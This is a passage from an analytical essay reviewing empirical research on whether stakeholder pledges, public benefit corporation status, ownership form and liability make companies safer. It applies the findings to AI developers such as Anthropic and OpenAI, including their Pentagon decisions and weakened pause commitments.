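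About 54% of companies in the weighted sample had at least one violation in a given year. Signatories were 21.2 percentage points more likely to have one, which implies a rate of roughly 65% for signatories and 44% for their peers. The gap did not shrink significantly after they signed.

Dammann and Lawrence (2024), in *CEOs’ Endorsements of Stakeholder Values*, judged the 2019 signatories more favourably. They used ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance from the data company Refinitiv, and checked which companies left Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The table combines the two studies.

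| Measure | Signatories compared with other companies | Change after signing |
|---|---|---|
| Any federal violation | 21.2 points more likely | No significant improvement |
| Labour violation | 14.3 points more likely | No significant improvement |
| Environmental violation | 10.8 points more likely | No significant improvement |
| Carbon emissions | No better, sometimes worse | No significant improvement |
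| Refinitiv rating for communities | Higher | Improved |
| Refinitiv rating for employees | Higher | Improved, but the result depends on the method |
| Ending business in Russia | Slightly more likely | Not applicable |

The studies disagree mainly because they measure different things. Raghunandan and Rajgopal also found that rating agencies scored signatories above their peers. But they had earlier found that such ratings reflect how much a company discloses about its social record and are unrelated to its violations or emissions. A rising community rating may therefore reflect better treatment of communities or just more disclosure. Dammann and Lawrence reply that investors care about the ratings, so anything that predicts them is useful. That is a fair point about investors, but the ratings are little help to people who want to know how a signatory treats the communities near its factories.

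Penalties are an imperfect measure too, because they show only the violations inspectors found, and inspectors may visit famous companies more often. The pandemic also made 2020 an unusual year, although Raghunandan and Rajgopal got similar results when they compared 2017–2018 with 2020–2021. With only 141 signatories and a short follow-up, they could easily have missed a modest improvement.

The exits from Russia are the most interesting evidence in the pledge's favour, because leaving a country is costly and hard to fake. But the result is somewhat fragile. When Dammann and Lawrence also counted companies that had only suspended or reduced their Russian business, the difference was statistically significant in some versions of the test but not others. Well-known brands also probably faced more public pressure to leave, and controlling for their finances may not fully account for that.

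Dammann and Lawrence explain their findings through selection. Executives who don't share the statement's values have more reason not to sign, because they are more likely to violate those values later and be publicly embarrassed. Investors can therefore learn something about an executive from the signature, even if signing doesn't change how the executive runs the company. A safety pledge from the head of an AI company could be informative in the same way, at least while that person is in charge.

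They also found that companies with stronger defences against shareholders, such as poison pills and staggered boards, were less likely to sign. Evidence about signatories therefore comes disproportionately from companies whose shareholders can replace the board relatively easily.

### What directors bargained for when they sold

Constituency statutes let directors consider employees, suppliers and communities, and the sale of a company is an obvious time to do so. Directors could ask the buyer to keep a factory open or guarantee severance pay in return for a slightly lower price. They also can't say that the law forced them to ignore workers, as Delaware directors can when they sell a company for cash.

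In *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain*, Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita (2022) examined more than 100 sales to private equity firms in states with these statutes. Such firms buy whole companies to resell them later. Directors negotiated gains for shareholders, executives and themselves, but generally obtained nothing for stakeholders, even though private equity takeovers often put stakeholders at risk. A small minority of the deals included some protection for stakeholders, but it was mostly cosmetic.

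One objection is that stakeholders may not have needed the board's help. Some employees already have contracts that give them benefits if they lose their jobs, and some suppliers have similar terms. Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita answer that legislators passed the statutes because they thought such contracts didn't protect stakeholders enough.

A more serious weakness is that the sample contains only companies that directors agreed to sell, so it leaves out any bid a board rejected out of concern for the workforce. The study found that directors who sold rarely used their permission, but it does not measure how often boards used it to refuse a sale.

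These directors also had less reason than usual to fear being voted out, because many were about to lose their seats anyway. They still bargained for shareholders and themselves, so fear of dismissal can't be the only thing that keeps boards loyal to shareholders. Directors who own shares gain from a higher price, and many may believe their job is to get one.

### Did state laws make companies more inventive?

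Other research on constituency statutes is more encouraging. States passed the statutes in different years, so economists can compare companies in a state that has just passed one with companies in states that have not. If the average company's patents rise from 10 to 13 a year in the first state and from 10 to 12 elsewhere, the estimated effect of the law is one extra patent per company a year. This method, called difference-in-differences, avoids much of the selection problem because legislators rather than companies decide when to pass the law.

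*Impact of stakeholder orientation on innovation* (Flammer and Kacperczyk, 2016) found that companies produced significantly more patents after their states passed these statutes, and that each patent received more citations from other patents. The trade news site I-Connect007 puts the rise in citations at 6.3% or more. Kacperczyk suggested to the site that workers who feel protected are more willing to take the risks that lead to breakthroughs. *Stakeholder orientation and product market performance* (Lu and Wei, 2024) used the same kind of comparison and found that the statutes raised sales growth by 1.7%, with a larger effect at companies that rely heavily on labour.

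This explanation is hard to reconcile with the private equity sales. If directors almost never used the statutes to protect workers when it mattered most, it is unclear why workers would have felt much safer. Boards may have treated employees better in ordinary years and stopped once a buyer appeared, or something other than concern for workers may have produced the extra patents.

Karpoff and Wittry (2018), in *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments*, give several reasons to suspect the second explanation. They study state antitakeover laws, and most constituency statutes date from the same takeover wave. The effect of any one antitakeover law depends on the state's other takeover laws, the company's existing defences and court rulings. Some companies also helped bring about the laws that protected them, so for those companies the law was not an outside event. When Karpoff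 and Wittry accounted for these details in nine earlier studies, the results changed substantially.

*The Law and Finance of Anti-Takeover Statutes* (2014) goes further, arguing that the standard statutes barely help a company resist a hostile bid because boards can already use the poison pill, a more powerful defence. If that is right, studies that find large effects from these laws are probably measuring the effects of something else. Karpoff and Wittry do not accept that the laws had no effect on takeovers, but they agree that researchers have often misread the results.

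Suppose a state passes a constituency statute and two other takeover laws within a few years. Managers worry less about losing their jobs and spend more on long-term research, which leads to more patents. A researcher studying the constituency statute could attribute the extra patents to its permission to consider workers, when the cause was that shareholders had become less able to replace the managers. The patents would then be evidence that shareholders' control over managers affects how companies behave.

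The criticism does not prove that Flammer and Kacperczyk are wrong, and economists still use the statutes this way. *Stakeholders* (Plausibly Exogenous, 2025), a newsletter entry on natural experiments, lists a 2025 study that uses them to examine conflict between shareholders and employees. But even if the innovation results are correct, they have little bearing on safety. A company whose staff take more risks and invent more may be good for the economy without being more careful about what it releases.

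### Who invests in public benefit corporations

Critics say the PBC form lets companies pass off ordinary profit-seeking as something nobler. Most of the quantitative research on PBCs is about funding, which is much easier to observe than conduct. *The Future or Fancy?* (Dorff, Hicks and Davidoff Solomon, 2021) examined whether venture capital funds, which invest in young companies, would back PBCs. Kiplinger's *What Are Public Benefit Corporations (PBCs)?*, apparently describing the same research, describes a sample of 295 Delaware PBCs that raised private money between 2013 and 2019. Venture funds put $2.5 billion into them, at a rate similar to that for conventional companies.

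Dorff and colleagues argue that PBC status may have been a secondary factor for these investors. If so, their investments reveal little about whether they would accept lower returns for a public benefit. Dorff and colleagues also expected PBC investment to stay mostly in small, new companies for some time. OpenAI and Anthropic have since become very large exceptions.

A newer study, Chen and Mezzanotti's *Breaking with Shareholder Primacy* (2026), finds a bigger difference. Using data on every Delaware PBC, it finds that PBCs raise venture capital at twice the rate of traditional corporations. Investment in PBCs increased when venture firms raised funds with a social aim, and fell after some states adopted policies against ESG investing, which restricted the institutions that fund venture firms. The main weakness is again selection, since founders who choose the form may be more ambitious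 or better connected than average and might have raised more money anyway.

Investment responds to investors' preferences, which still suggests that the label carries some information. This response also suggests how PBC status could affect conduct while shareholders keep control. If the status attracts shareholders like those Hart and Zingales describe, who would give up some profit to avoid harm, a cautious board is less likely to face a revolt. But investment fell after the anti-ESG policies, which shows that this support can weaken for political reasons unrelated to the company.

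A stock exchange listing makes it harder to keep sympathetic shareholders, since anyone can buy the shares. Grunin Center's *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law* (2025) reports that more Delaware companies have been converting to public benefit corporations (PBCs), both before and after going public, since the state made this easier in 2020. *Converting to a Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*, an undated guide by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, counts 15 listed PBCs and thousands of private ones. Even if the number of listed PBCs has since doubled, it would be hard to separate the effect of PBC status from the effects of other differences between companies, such as their industry.

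Dammann (2024), in *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations*, found that the charters of listed PBCs vary widely and that some make only a weak commitment. According to the paper, limitations in the statute's default rules also undermine PBC status as a commitment, so a company that wants to bind itself has to add its own terms. A study that grouped all listed PBCs together could therefore miss an effect that exists only in companies with strong charters. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon question the form's remaining value for a listed company now that shareholders can abandon PBC status more easily.

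### Reports and lost labels

There is much less research on how PBCs treat people. Delaware lets them keep their benefit reports private, so researchers often have nothing to compare. Most other states require an annual report that uses an outside standard, but companies don't always comply, as xAI's missing reports in Nevada showed.

B Corp certification is a separate label that the nonprofit B Lab awards to companies that meet its standards. To hold it, a company must also change its legal form where the law allows. Market Realist's *Investing in a Public Benefit Corporation* reports that the online marketplace Etsy had to give up its certification because it could not convert to a PBC within the required period. This is not evidence that Etsy began treating its sellers or workers worse.

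Companies that drop a label could in principle provide better evidence than companies that adopt one. If the label restrained them, their conduct should get worse after they drop it, compared with similar companies that keep it. But the evidence so far consists mostly of single cases such as xAI. xAI held the label only briefly, and we can't tell from its case alone how it would have behaved if it had kept the label.

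### When the board already wants to act

Michael Dorff, a law professor who co-wrote the venture capital study, calls benefit corporation statutes "good reinforcement tools but not good enforcement tools" in a later book. They can help a board that wants to pursue a social purpose, but won't make an unwilling board do so. Joo (2026), in *A Response to Becoming a Public Benefit Corporation by Michael Dorff*, agrees but is more pessimistic, because at best such laws make it easier to behave responsibly for companies that already want to.

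*A Strong First Step* (2026) reasonably replies that boards that take their balancing duty seriously will consider all the costs and benefits of a decision, not only its effect on profit. A director who worries about safety can cite the duty in a meeting, and colleagues who might have dismissed the worry then have to discuss it. The studies of funding and charters could not detect this kind of effect, because it happens in private and may change only a few close decisions. It would still matter a great deal if one of those decisions concerned a dangerous AI model.

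The reply depends on directors taking the duty seriously, so selection matters for companies as well as for researchers. Shareholders who choose the board can elect people who care about the mission, or replace them with people who don't. A permission or a promise seems most likely to change conduct when the directors are already sympathetic and the cost to shareholders is modest. If the findings hold up, better treatment of local communities and a prompt exit from Russia would both fit that description.

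This research includes hardly any cases of a board giving up a large and certain profit to protect outsiders. The private equity sales come closest, since a buyer would presumably have paid less for a company with obligations to its workers, and directors in those sales rarely asked for such obligations. A six-month delay would cost an AI company much more than a severance package. Because shareholders can elect a new board, there is little reason to expect a pledge or PBC status to produce that delay unless the directors already wanted it and enough shareholders would tolerate it.

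## Do different owners and boards lead to safer conduct?

Who controls a company seems to affect how much it endangers outsiders, but a wish to protect outsiders explains little of the difference. Profit-seeking owners apparently ran nuclear plants at least as safely as price-regulated utilities did, because an unsafe plant cost them money. In nursing homes and savings institutions, where much of the harm from poor care or bad loans fell on other people, owners with stronger profit incentives did worse.

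Pledges and PBC status leave shareholders in control, so we can't learn from them what happens when someone else is in control. Economists have studied this by comparing companies with different kinds of owners, or by following the same sites before and after a sale or a change in the law. None of this research is about AI, so its relevance depends on how closely the owners' incentives resemble those at an AI developer.

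### Who owns the polluter

Hart and Zingales predicted that listed companies would gradually make less ethical decisions, because each of their many shareholders feels little responsibility for what the company does. Shive and Forster (2019) tested this in *Corporate governance and pollution externalities of public and private firms*, using data on American greenhouse gas emissions from 2007 to 2016. They matched Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) records to the accounts of 2,345 companies, and adjusted for industry, state, size, debt and the share of assets held as plant and equipment.

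Independent private companies emitted 33% less than comparable listed ones, and 72% less among the largest emitters. They were also less likely to incur EPA penalties, though this result was weaker when Shive and Forster paired each private company with a similar listed one. Private companies with private equity owners emitted about as much as listed companies, so being private doesn't seem to be enough to make a company cleaner. Investors in a private AI company who hope to sell their shares at a large profit are probably more like private equity owners than like a family that plans to keep its business.

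Before Shive and Forster made their adjustments, independent private companies emitted more per dollar of revenue than listed ones. They were also more common in heavily polluting industries, and made up only about 8% of the companies with emissions data. Many of the private energy companies were cooperatives, which are owned by their customers, and farmers held most of another company in the sample, Golden Grain Energy. Some of the difference may therefore reflect whether a company is owned by investors or customers, rather than whether it is listed.

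*Firm Ownership and Pollution*, a theoretical paper, gives a reason why ownership could affect pollution. Large and small shareholders breathe the same air, but if a filter costs the company $1 million, a sole owner loses $1 million, while someone who owns a thousandth of the company loses $1,000 for the same improvement. Small shareholders should therefore vote for cleaner production. This seems to contradict Shive and Forster, since listed companies have the most small shareholders, but those shareholders rarely get to vote on emissions. Members of a cooperative may have more influence over its emissions.

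Shive and Forster also found that listed companies under more short-term pressure over earnings emitted more, while those with larger boards and more mutual fund ownership emitted less. Poison pills and staggered boards, which protect directors from shareholders, made no difference. Directors who are safe from shareholders may still have no particular interest in the people living near the factory, and the same may be true of other kinds of guardians.

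The way shareholders pay managers may be part of the explanation. Chen and Wittry (2026) argue in *Production and externalities* that when shareholders find it expensive to watch managers closely, they rely more on performance pay, which encourages profitable practices that harm outsiders. On this account, shareholders can encourage harm without wanting it. One of the paper's examples is a drug company that markets opioids aggressively and causes harm far beyond any damages it will have to pay.

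### When parent companies stopped paying for clean-ups

Owners of dirty companies may differ from owners of clean ones in ways that statistical adjustment cannot remove. Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, avoided this problem by studying a change in liability that left ownership the same.

American law lets the EPA charge polluters for cleaning up toxic sites. The worst sites cost an average of $43 million to clean up. If a subsidiary can't pay, the EPA may try to charge its parent company. Before 1998, some federal appeals courts held a parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary or could have controlled it. In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court limited this kind of liability to parents that had directly operated the polluting site. If a subsidiary with $50 million of assets left a $200 million mess, a parent in the stricter regions risked having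 to pay the other $150 million before the ruling. Afterward, it could usually leave that cost to the public.

Akey and Appel compared plants in those regions with plants elsewhere, where the ruling changed little. Their sample covered 6,953 parent companies, and they compared plants with the same parent and plants that used the same chemicals. Over the next five years, toxic ground pollution rose by 5–9% at the plants whose parents had gained protection. Those plants made 15–17% fewer pollution-reducing changes to their equipment and processes. They did not produce more or hire more people.

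The increase came mainly from subsidiaries in weak financial condition, which were the most likely to leave a bill unpaid. It was also larger when the parent was listed and when its executives' pay rewarded risk-taking. Shares in the parents with the most to gain rose by about 1% around the court's oral arguments, so investors seem to have understood what the case was worth to them.

This is good evidence that liability changes conduct even when the owners' goals stay the same. The effect is modest, but the ruling affected only one way to hold parent companies liable, for one kind of pollution. The evidence is also relevant to AI subsidiaries such as SpaceX's xAI. A parent that can keep a subsidiary's profits without being liable for its debts has less reason to pay for precautions. Strine's proposal to pass claims up the chain of ownership would remove that protection.

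### Nuclear plants under profit-seeking owners

Nuclear power is a closer parallel to frontier AI, because in both a very rare accident could do enormous damage. From the late 1990s, American utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent power producers. The utilities had charged regulated prices that covered their costs. The new owners sold electricity at market prices and kept whatever they earned, and some policymakers feared they would cut corners on safety.

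Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the reactors that were sold with those that were not, before and after the sales. She looked at unplanned power changes that indicate a malfunction, fires, serious enforcement actions and workers' exposure to radiation. All four fell at the sold reactors relative to the others. The sold reactors also ran more of the time, which might have given them more opportunities for something to go wrong. Earlier research had found that their output rose by 10 percentage points.

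Hausman thinks the owners became more careful because accidents now cost them more. A reactor costs little to run once built, so each day of a shutdown loses a lot of money. A regulated utility had less to lose because its customers largely covered its costs.

The result has not held up very well. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as errors in the data and methods and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. When they used only the years before 2008, or left out 2008 and 2009, they detected no effect. Hausman (2019) answered their criticisms in a published comment. A cautious reading is that the sales did not visibly harm safety and may have improved it.

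Even that reading fits poorly with the stakeholder case, which predicts that stronger profit incentives make plants more dangerous. But most of the utilities were also investor-owned. The study compares investors who gained a lot from avoiding shutdowns with investors who gained less, and no reactor in it had an owner whose main goal was public safety.

Nobody can measure the chance of a meltdown directly, so Hausman assumes that plants with fewer small incidents are less likely to have a catastrophic one. Her explanation requires a regulator that can close an unsafe plant, because otherwise an owner could keep a faulty reactor running. She warns that an owner might skip repairs at a plant that will soon close. She also thinks profit alone will never give owners enough reason to prevent the worst accident, because their liability is limited.

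Liability can make up part of that shortfall. American reactor owners must make payments after a serious accident to help cover its cost. *Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987) examined these payments when the required cover was about $660 million, and concluded that larger payments give owners a stronger incentive to install safety systems quickly. Apart from ordinary lawsuits, AI developers face no comparable payments after a disaster.

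### Nursing homes that private equity firms bought

Safety and profit are less closely linked in nursing homes than at the nuclear plants, where that link seems to have helped, because patients often can't judge the quality of care and the government usually pays for it. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) covers about 12,400 American nursing homes between 2000 and 2017, including 1,674 that private equity firms bought. All of the homes were run for profit before and after the sales, but private equity firms usually borrow heavily to buy a business and want to resell it within a few years.

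The sample contains 4.2 million short-stay patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. A simple comparison suggests that buyouts raised the death rate during the stay and the following 90 days by 0.3 percentage points, or about 2%. But the homes also admitted healthier patients after a buyout, so this comparison would understate the harm.

To correct for this, Gupta and colleagues used the fact that people tend to choose a nursing home close by, at a median distance of 4.8 miles. Someone who lives near a home owned by a private equity firm is more likely to go there, and living near it should not otherwise affect her chance of survival. Comparing patients on this basis, they found that the buyouts raised deaths by 11%. *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients*, an earlier version of the paper, put the increase at 10% and estimated that it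 amounted to 20,150 additional deaths over twelve years.

Staffing is a likely cause. After a buyout, nursing assistants, who provide most of the daily care, worked 3% fewer hours per patient. The homes increased the number of registered nurses and seem to have maintained care for their sickest patients. Interest payments more than tripled, and care got worse mainly at homes with larger debts and at those that depended most on Medicare. So debt may have contributed to the decline, along with the owners' desire for profit.

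However, Gupta and colleagues cite research on five Ohio chains that found little evidence of worse care. They also cite a study in which private equity owners improved staffing where homes faced more competition and reduced it where they faced less. Penn LDI's *Nursing Home Closures Held Steady Despite the Pandemic But Rural Access Worsened* reports that staffing hours fell after changes of ownership in general, so the disruption of a sale may explain part of the decline.

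Still, most of the newer evidence links private equity ownership to worse patient outcomes. U.S. Right to Know's *When profit kills*, an article by a campaign group, describes a review of 12 nursing home studies that linked private equity ownership to less staffing and more deaths. In hospitals, Applied Radiology's *Study Links Private Equity Hospital Acquisitions to Higher Emergency Department Mortality* (2025) covers research on more than a million emergency visits, including visits to 49 hospitals that private equity firms had bought. Newser's *ER Deaths Climb After Private Equity Takes Over* (2025) reports the increase as seven extra deaths per 10,000 visits, or 13%.

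Shive and Forster mention studies in which restaurants' health records and workplace safety improved after private equity buyouts. A failed inspection or an injured worker costs the owner money fairly quickly, much like a reactor shutdown, whereas a few more elderly patients can die in a nursing home without reducing its revenue much. An AI company will presumably fix the failures its customers notice. The unexplained behaviour that worries the safety staff in the earlier example is more like the harm in the nursing homes, because customers can't see it before launch.

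Gupta and colleagues' results show that the strength of the profit incentive matters even among owners who all want profit. They don't show that nonprofit homes are safer, because the study covered only for-profit homes.

### Savings institutions without shareholders

Thrifts are American savings institutions that mainly make home loans. Shareholders own some of them, while others are mutuals, which have no shareholders and in principle belong to their depositors. Thrifts are unusually good for studying the effect of ownership because both kinds follow the same rules and have government-insured deposits.

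Deposit insurance gives a thrift's shareholders the same reason to gamble as the AI company's shareholders in the invented example. Suppose a thrift has $5 million of its own capital and can make a loan that has an equal chance of gaining $20 million or losing $30 million. In millions of dollars, the expected results are:

shareholders: 50% × 20 − 50% × 5 = +7.5

deposit insurer: −50% × 25 = −12.5

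society: 7.5 − 12.5 = −5

Shareholders would want the loan. The manager of a mutual would probably refuse it, because she has no shares that would rise in value if it succeeded and would lose her job if it failed.

*Organizational form and risk taking in the savings and loan industry* (Esty, 1997) found that thrifts with shareholders had more variable profits than mutuals from 1982 to 1988, during a crisis that destroyed many thrifts. Mutuals that converted to shareholder ownership also moved into riskier assets. A companion paper, *A case study of organizational form and risk shifting* (Esty, 1997), followed two thrifts that had been similar until 1983. One adopted a riskier strategy only after converting and eventually failed, though its controlling shareholders had received large payouts.

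The pattern reappeared in the next crisis. *Organizational Form and Thrift Risk During the US Housing Boom and Bust* (Balla, Prescott and Rosenberger, 2025) examines 1,160 small and medium-sized thrifts. Between 2007 and 2013, 11.5% of those with shareholders failed, compared with 2.3% of the mutuals. Loans to property developers were the main danger, and thrifts with shareholders had made more of them during the boom.

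The two groups differed in other ways, so ownership doesn't explain the whole gap. After adjusting for capital, earnings, types of loan and the local economy, Balla and colleagues estimated that an average thrift's chance of failure would rise from about 2.5% to 4.4% if every thrift had shareholders. This estimate may understate the effect, because adjusting for developer loans removes some of the risk that shareholders had encouraged. But the remaining difference was not statistically significant among thrifts under the main federal supervisor. Thrifts whose managers wanted to take risks may also have been the ones that chose to convert to shareholder ownership.

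Mutual thrifts were safer partly because they had no shareholders who would have gained from a gamble, not because their managers were kinder. Depositors rarely vote, and some mutual savings banks had trustees who chose their own successors, as Anthropic's trustees do. Economists who study thrifts expect managers with so little oversight to pay themselves too much and run the business inefficiently, but also to avoid risks that could end their careers.

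This supports keeping a guardian's pay separate from the company's share price, as Anthropic has done with its trustees. A thrift manager's caution was aimed only at keeping the thrift alive. Because the deposit insurer pays only when a thrift fails, a manager who protected her own interests also protected the insurer. An AI company, however, could profit from releasing a model that harms many people, and a guardian who cared only about the company's survival would have no reason to object.

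### Boards with workers on them

A German reform in 1994 created something close to an experiment on worker directors. Companies with fewer than 500 employees that incorporated after the reform no longer had to give workers a third of the seats on their supervisory boards, while older ones still did. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) compares companies that incorporated shortly before and after the cutoff. As a check, it makes the same comparison among limited liability companies, which the reform did not affect.

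Worker directors had no detectable effect on wages or workers' share of income. Companies with them had 40–50% more long-term capital, such as buildings and machines. These findings contradict the prediction that workers would use their seats to demand higher pay and owners would respond by investing less. NBER's *Worker Representation on Company Boards Raises Investment* adds that shareholders' profits and the companies' access to outside finance did not appear to suffer.

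A third of the seats gives workers a voice but not control, so it is not very surprising that wages stayed the same. Bebchuk and Tallarita's point that a majority can outvote any one group's directors seems to apply here. The study also measured wages and investment, and workers who care about those may not care about harm to outsiders. For an AI company, more investment could mean more data centres. The findings suggest that adding a few directors whom shareholders did not choose would harm the business less than critics fear. This mildly supports McDonnell and Rozenshtein's idea of letting a regulator appoint one or two.

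### Companies that foundations own

The Danish drug company Novo Nordisk is controlled by an industrial foundation, a type of owner somewhat like the OpenAI Foundation. Industrial foundations control businesses, usually because the founder gave them the shares. Their boards typically choose their own successors, and nobody can buy the foundations. If long-lasting control by people whom investors didn't choose were unworkable, companies owned this way should do badly.

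Companies owned by foundations seem to do well. *Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared foundation-owned companies in Denmark with other Danish companies. The foundation-owned companies had more stable ownership and less debt, replaced their managers less often, and survived longer. They also scored higher on an index of long-term behaviour in finance, investment and employment. Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever* quotes Steen Thomsen, who led the research, as saying that foundation-owned companies survive five times longer than other types of company.

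That figure needs some caution, because founders are more likely to leave a company to a foundation if the company has already succeeded. Low debt and long survival could also result from owners avoiding ambitious projects. Owners who replace managers less often might be patient, or they might be unable to remove poor ones. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023), which reviews research from Scandinavia, the Netherlands, Germany, Italy and the United States, calls the model financially sustainable and socially responsive, but warns that it depends on good governance, which "cannot be taken for granted".

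A company can plan for the long term without caring about outsiders. IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* praises Novo Nordisk for investing heavily in diabetes research. That research helps patients, but it also produces the drugs that Novo Nordisk sells, so it isn't evidence that the foundation would accept lower profits to prevent harm. The Danish studies are better evidence about control, since they show that a self-perpetuating body can own a large company for decades without ruining it, at least when its mission and the company's profits mostly align. The disputes at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI began when mission and profits conflicted.

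### Goals, liability or regulation?

Owners' goals, their liability and the regulations they face can all change how a company treats outsiders, and the effect of one is easy to mistake for the effect of another. The most useful comparisons are between cases that differ in only one of the three.

| Comparison | What differed | What stayed the same | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants before and after the Bestfoods ruling | Parent's liability | Parent company and chemicals | 5–9% more toxic ground pollution |
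| Reactors that utilities sold or kept | Owner and price regulation | Safety regulator | No visible harm, possibly an improvement |
| Nursing homes with and without a buyout | Owner's time horizon and debt | For-profit status and Medicare's payment rules | 11% more deaths |
| Thrifts with and without shareholders | Who gains from a successful gamble | Regulation and deposit insurance | Fewer failures without shareholders |

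The case for liability is the clearest, because Akey and Appel could compare plants with the same parent company. Regulation probably explains why the nuclear plants stayed safe, but the study could not test this because every reactor had the same safety regulator. Medicare's payment rules may have contributed to the deaths in nursing homes. Gupta and colleagues think private equity owners would probably behave better if government payments rewarded good patient outcomes.

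The evidence on owners' goals is weaker. The thrifts show that removing shareholders can reduce danger, but their managers had personal reasons to be careful. The cooperatives among Shive and Forster's cleaner companies may have cared about pollution, or they may just have had different power plants. None of these studies isolates an owner who accepted lower profits mainly to protect strangers, which is what OpenAI and Anthropic are counting on their guardians to do.

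### What changes when the danger is a catastrophe

All of these studies rely on harm that happens often enough to count. Suppose each reactor has a one in 10,000 chance of a nuclear catastrophe each year, and new owners double it. Across fifty reactors over ten years, the expected number of catastrophes would rise from 0.05 to 0.1. There would very likely be no catastrophe under either set of owners, so the new owners would look as safe as the old ones.

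Economists count small incidents, but an owner who prevents those may not be preventing a large one. From 2001 to 2006, a thrift that lent heavily to developers could look profitable and sound, and the difference between careful and careless owners became obvious only when house prices fell. A few years without a disaster at an AI company would be similarly weak evidence that its owners were careful.

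AI companies also can't raise capital the way the safest thrifts did. Traditionally, a mutual could build up capital only by keeping its profits, which limited how fast it could grow. Since 1987, mutual thrifts have been able to sell outside investors a minority stake through a holding company, and 67 of the thrifts in the 2006 sample had this form. At OpenAI and Anthropic, investors similarly supply the money but cannot choose most of the directors. But these companies have sold investors far more than a minority stake, so many more people gain if a gamble succeeds.

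The nuclear result is the hardest to apply to AI. A reactor's owner knew that a regulator could close the plant, which would then earn nothing. AI has few mandatory standards and little enforcement so far, so a developer whose model narrowly avoids causing a disaster may lose no revenue. If regulators could suspend a model after a serious warning, profit-seeking owners would have a reason to investigate the warning before regulators acted. Until then, they have good commercial reasons to prevent outages and embarrassing errors, but much weaker ones to spend six months on a danger their customers have never seen.

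## Have AI companies with a protected mission made different decisions?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both given up revenue for safety, but there is little sign that their mission guardians were responsible. Founders, chief executives and safety staff seem to have made most of the cautious decisions. Both companies have weakened their promises to pause dangerous work, as Google and Meta have. OpenAI's guardian also did not prevent a serious failure of safeguards in 2026.

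A cautious decision is good evidence that a company's mission is protected only if the decision hurt the business and an ordinary company would have chosen differently. The evidence is stronger if the guardian had to insist on the decision, but outsiders can rarely tell whether that happened.

### Holding back Claude in 2022

Anthropic trained the first version of its Claude model in spring 2022 but did not release it until March 2023. It explained that month, in its essay *Core Views on AI Safety*, that it had preferred to use the model for safety research until the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while Anthropic waited. Anthropic gave up a chance to be first, though nobody can say how much it lost by waiting, since Claude might not have been as popular as ChatGPT.

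The founders made this decision before Anthropic set up the trust in 2023. OpenAI launched its chatbot while a nonprofit board controlled the business, whereas Anthropic waited even though no such body required it to.

The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, which was already selling access to similar models and had less reason to regard ChatGPT as a big step. Anthropic was young and short of computing power, and might have struggled to serve millions of users. Still, the founders' beliefs about AI are a better explanation than profit for why Anthropic kept a finished product off the market for most of a year.

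### Refusing the Pentagon's terms

In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Claude. Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and lost the contract (Future of Life Institute, *AI Safety Index*, 2026). The contract was worth up to $200 million, or about 1% of the $16.8 billion in revenue that Mowshowitz reports for the third quarter of 2026. The government's hostility hurt Anthropic more than losing the contract did, because the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, which threatened its sales to defence contractors. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's registration statement lists the Pentagon among the risks to investors.

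Dario Amodei rejected the demand publicly. The trust had not yet chosen a majority of the board, so it could not have used the board to force the decision. The trustees may have encouraged him, but there is no public evidence that he needed them.

Commercial interest explains part of the refusal. Giving in might have driven away staff who objected to military work, and a reputation for principle may appeal to customers. But a company that cared only about profit would probably have accepted the terms, because the government could do it far more damage than the contract was worth. OpenAI, whose guardian has stronger formal powers than Anthropic's, has a contract with the Pentagon, and xAI has promised to supply military AI "without ideological constraints", according to the Future of Life Institute.

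Anthropic's refusal was also narrow. The index lists Anthropic with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as companies that dropped earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026. An interviewer later asked Amodei whether Claude had played a part in an attack in Iran that reportedly killed about 120 children. He said he didn't know how the military had used Claude, but that the use did not cross the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision.

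### Dropping the promise to pause

In the same month, Anthropic weakened a rule that could have cost it much more than a Pentagon contract. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how it tests and safeguards increasingly capable models. Earlier versions committed it to stop developing or releasing any model it could not make safe enough, whatever its competitors did. The third version replaced this with a promise to consider a pause, depending partly on what competitors were doing.

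Under the earlier policy, the board had to approve changes after consulting the trust. There is no public sign that the trustees objected. One would expect trustees who guard a company's mission to question this change closely, because the old rule mattered most when stopping would be expensive. The trustees may have been persuaded that a pause by Anthropic alone would only let less careful companies take the lead. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

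Companies without a mission guardian did much the same. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause. One of its reviewers blamed Anthropic in particular, writing that its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents the findings as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have replaced it. Profit is enough to explain all four retreats, although the companies' leaders may also have believed that pausing unilaterally would achieve little.

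### "Not a safe AI company"

The day before Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, a group organised by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement accuses Anthropic of warning about recursively self-improving AI (AI that builds better AI) while racing to build it first, quietly weakening its safety pledges, and lobbying for self-serving regulation. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

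The signatories disagree about most other questions in AI. They include both AI safety researchers and accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible, according to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026). Oliver Hart, an economist who wants shareholders to be free to choose less harm, also signed, warning the public about a company that advertises itself as having made that choice.

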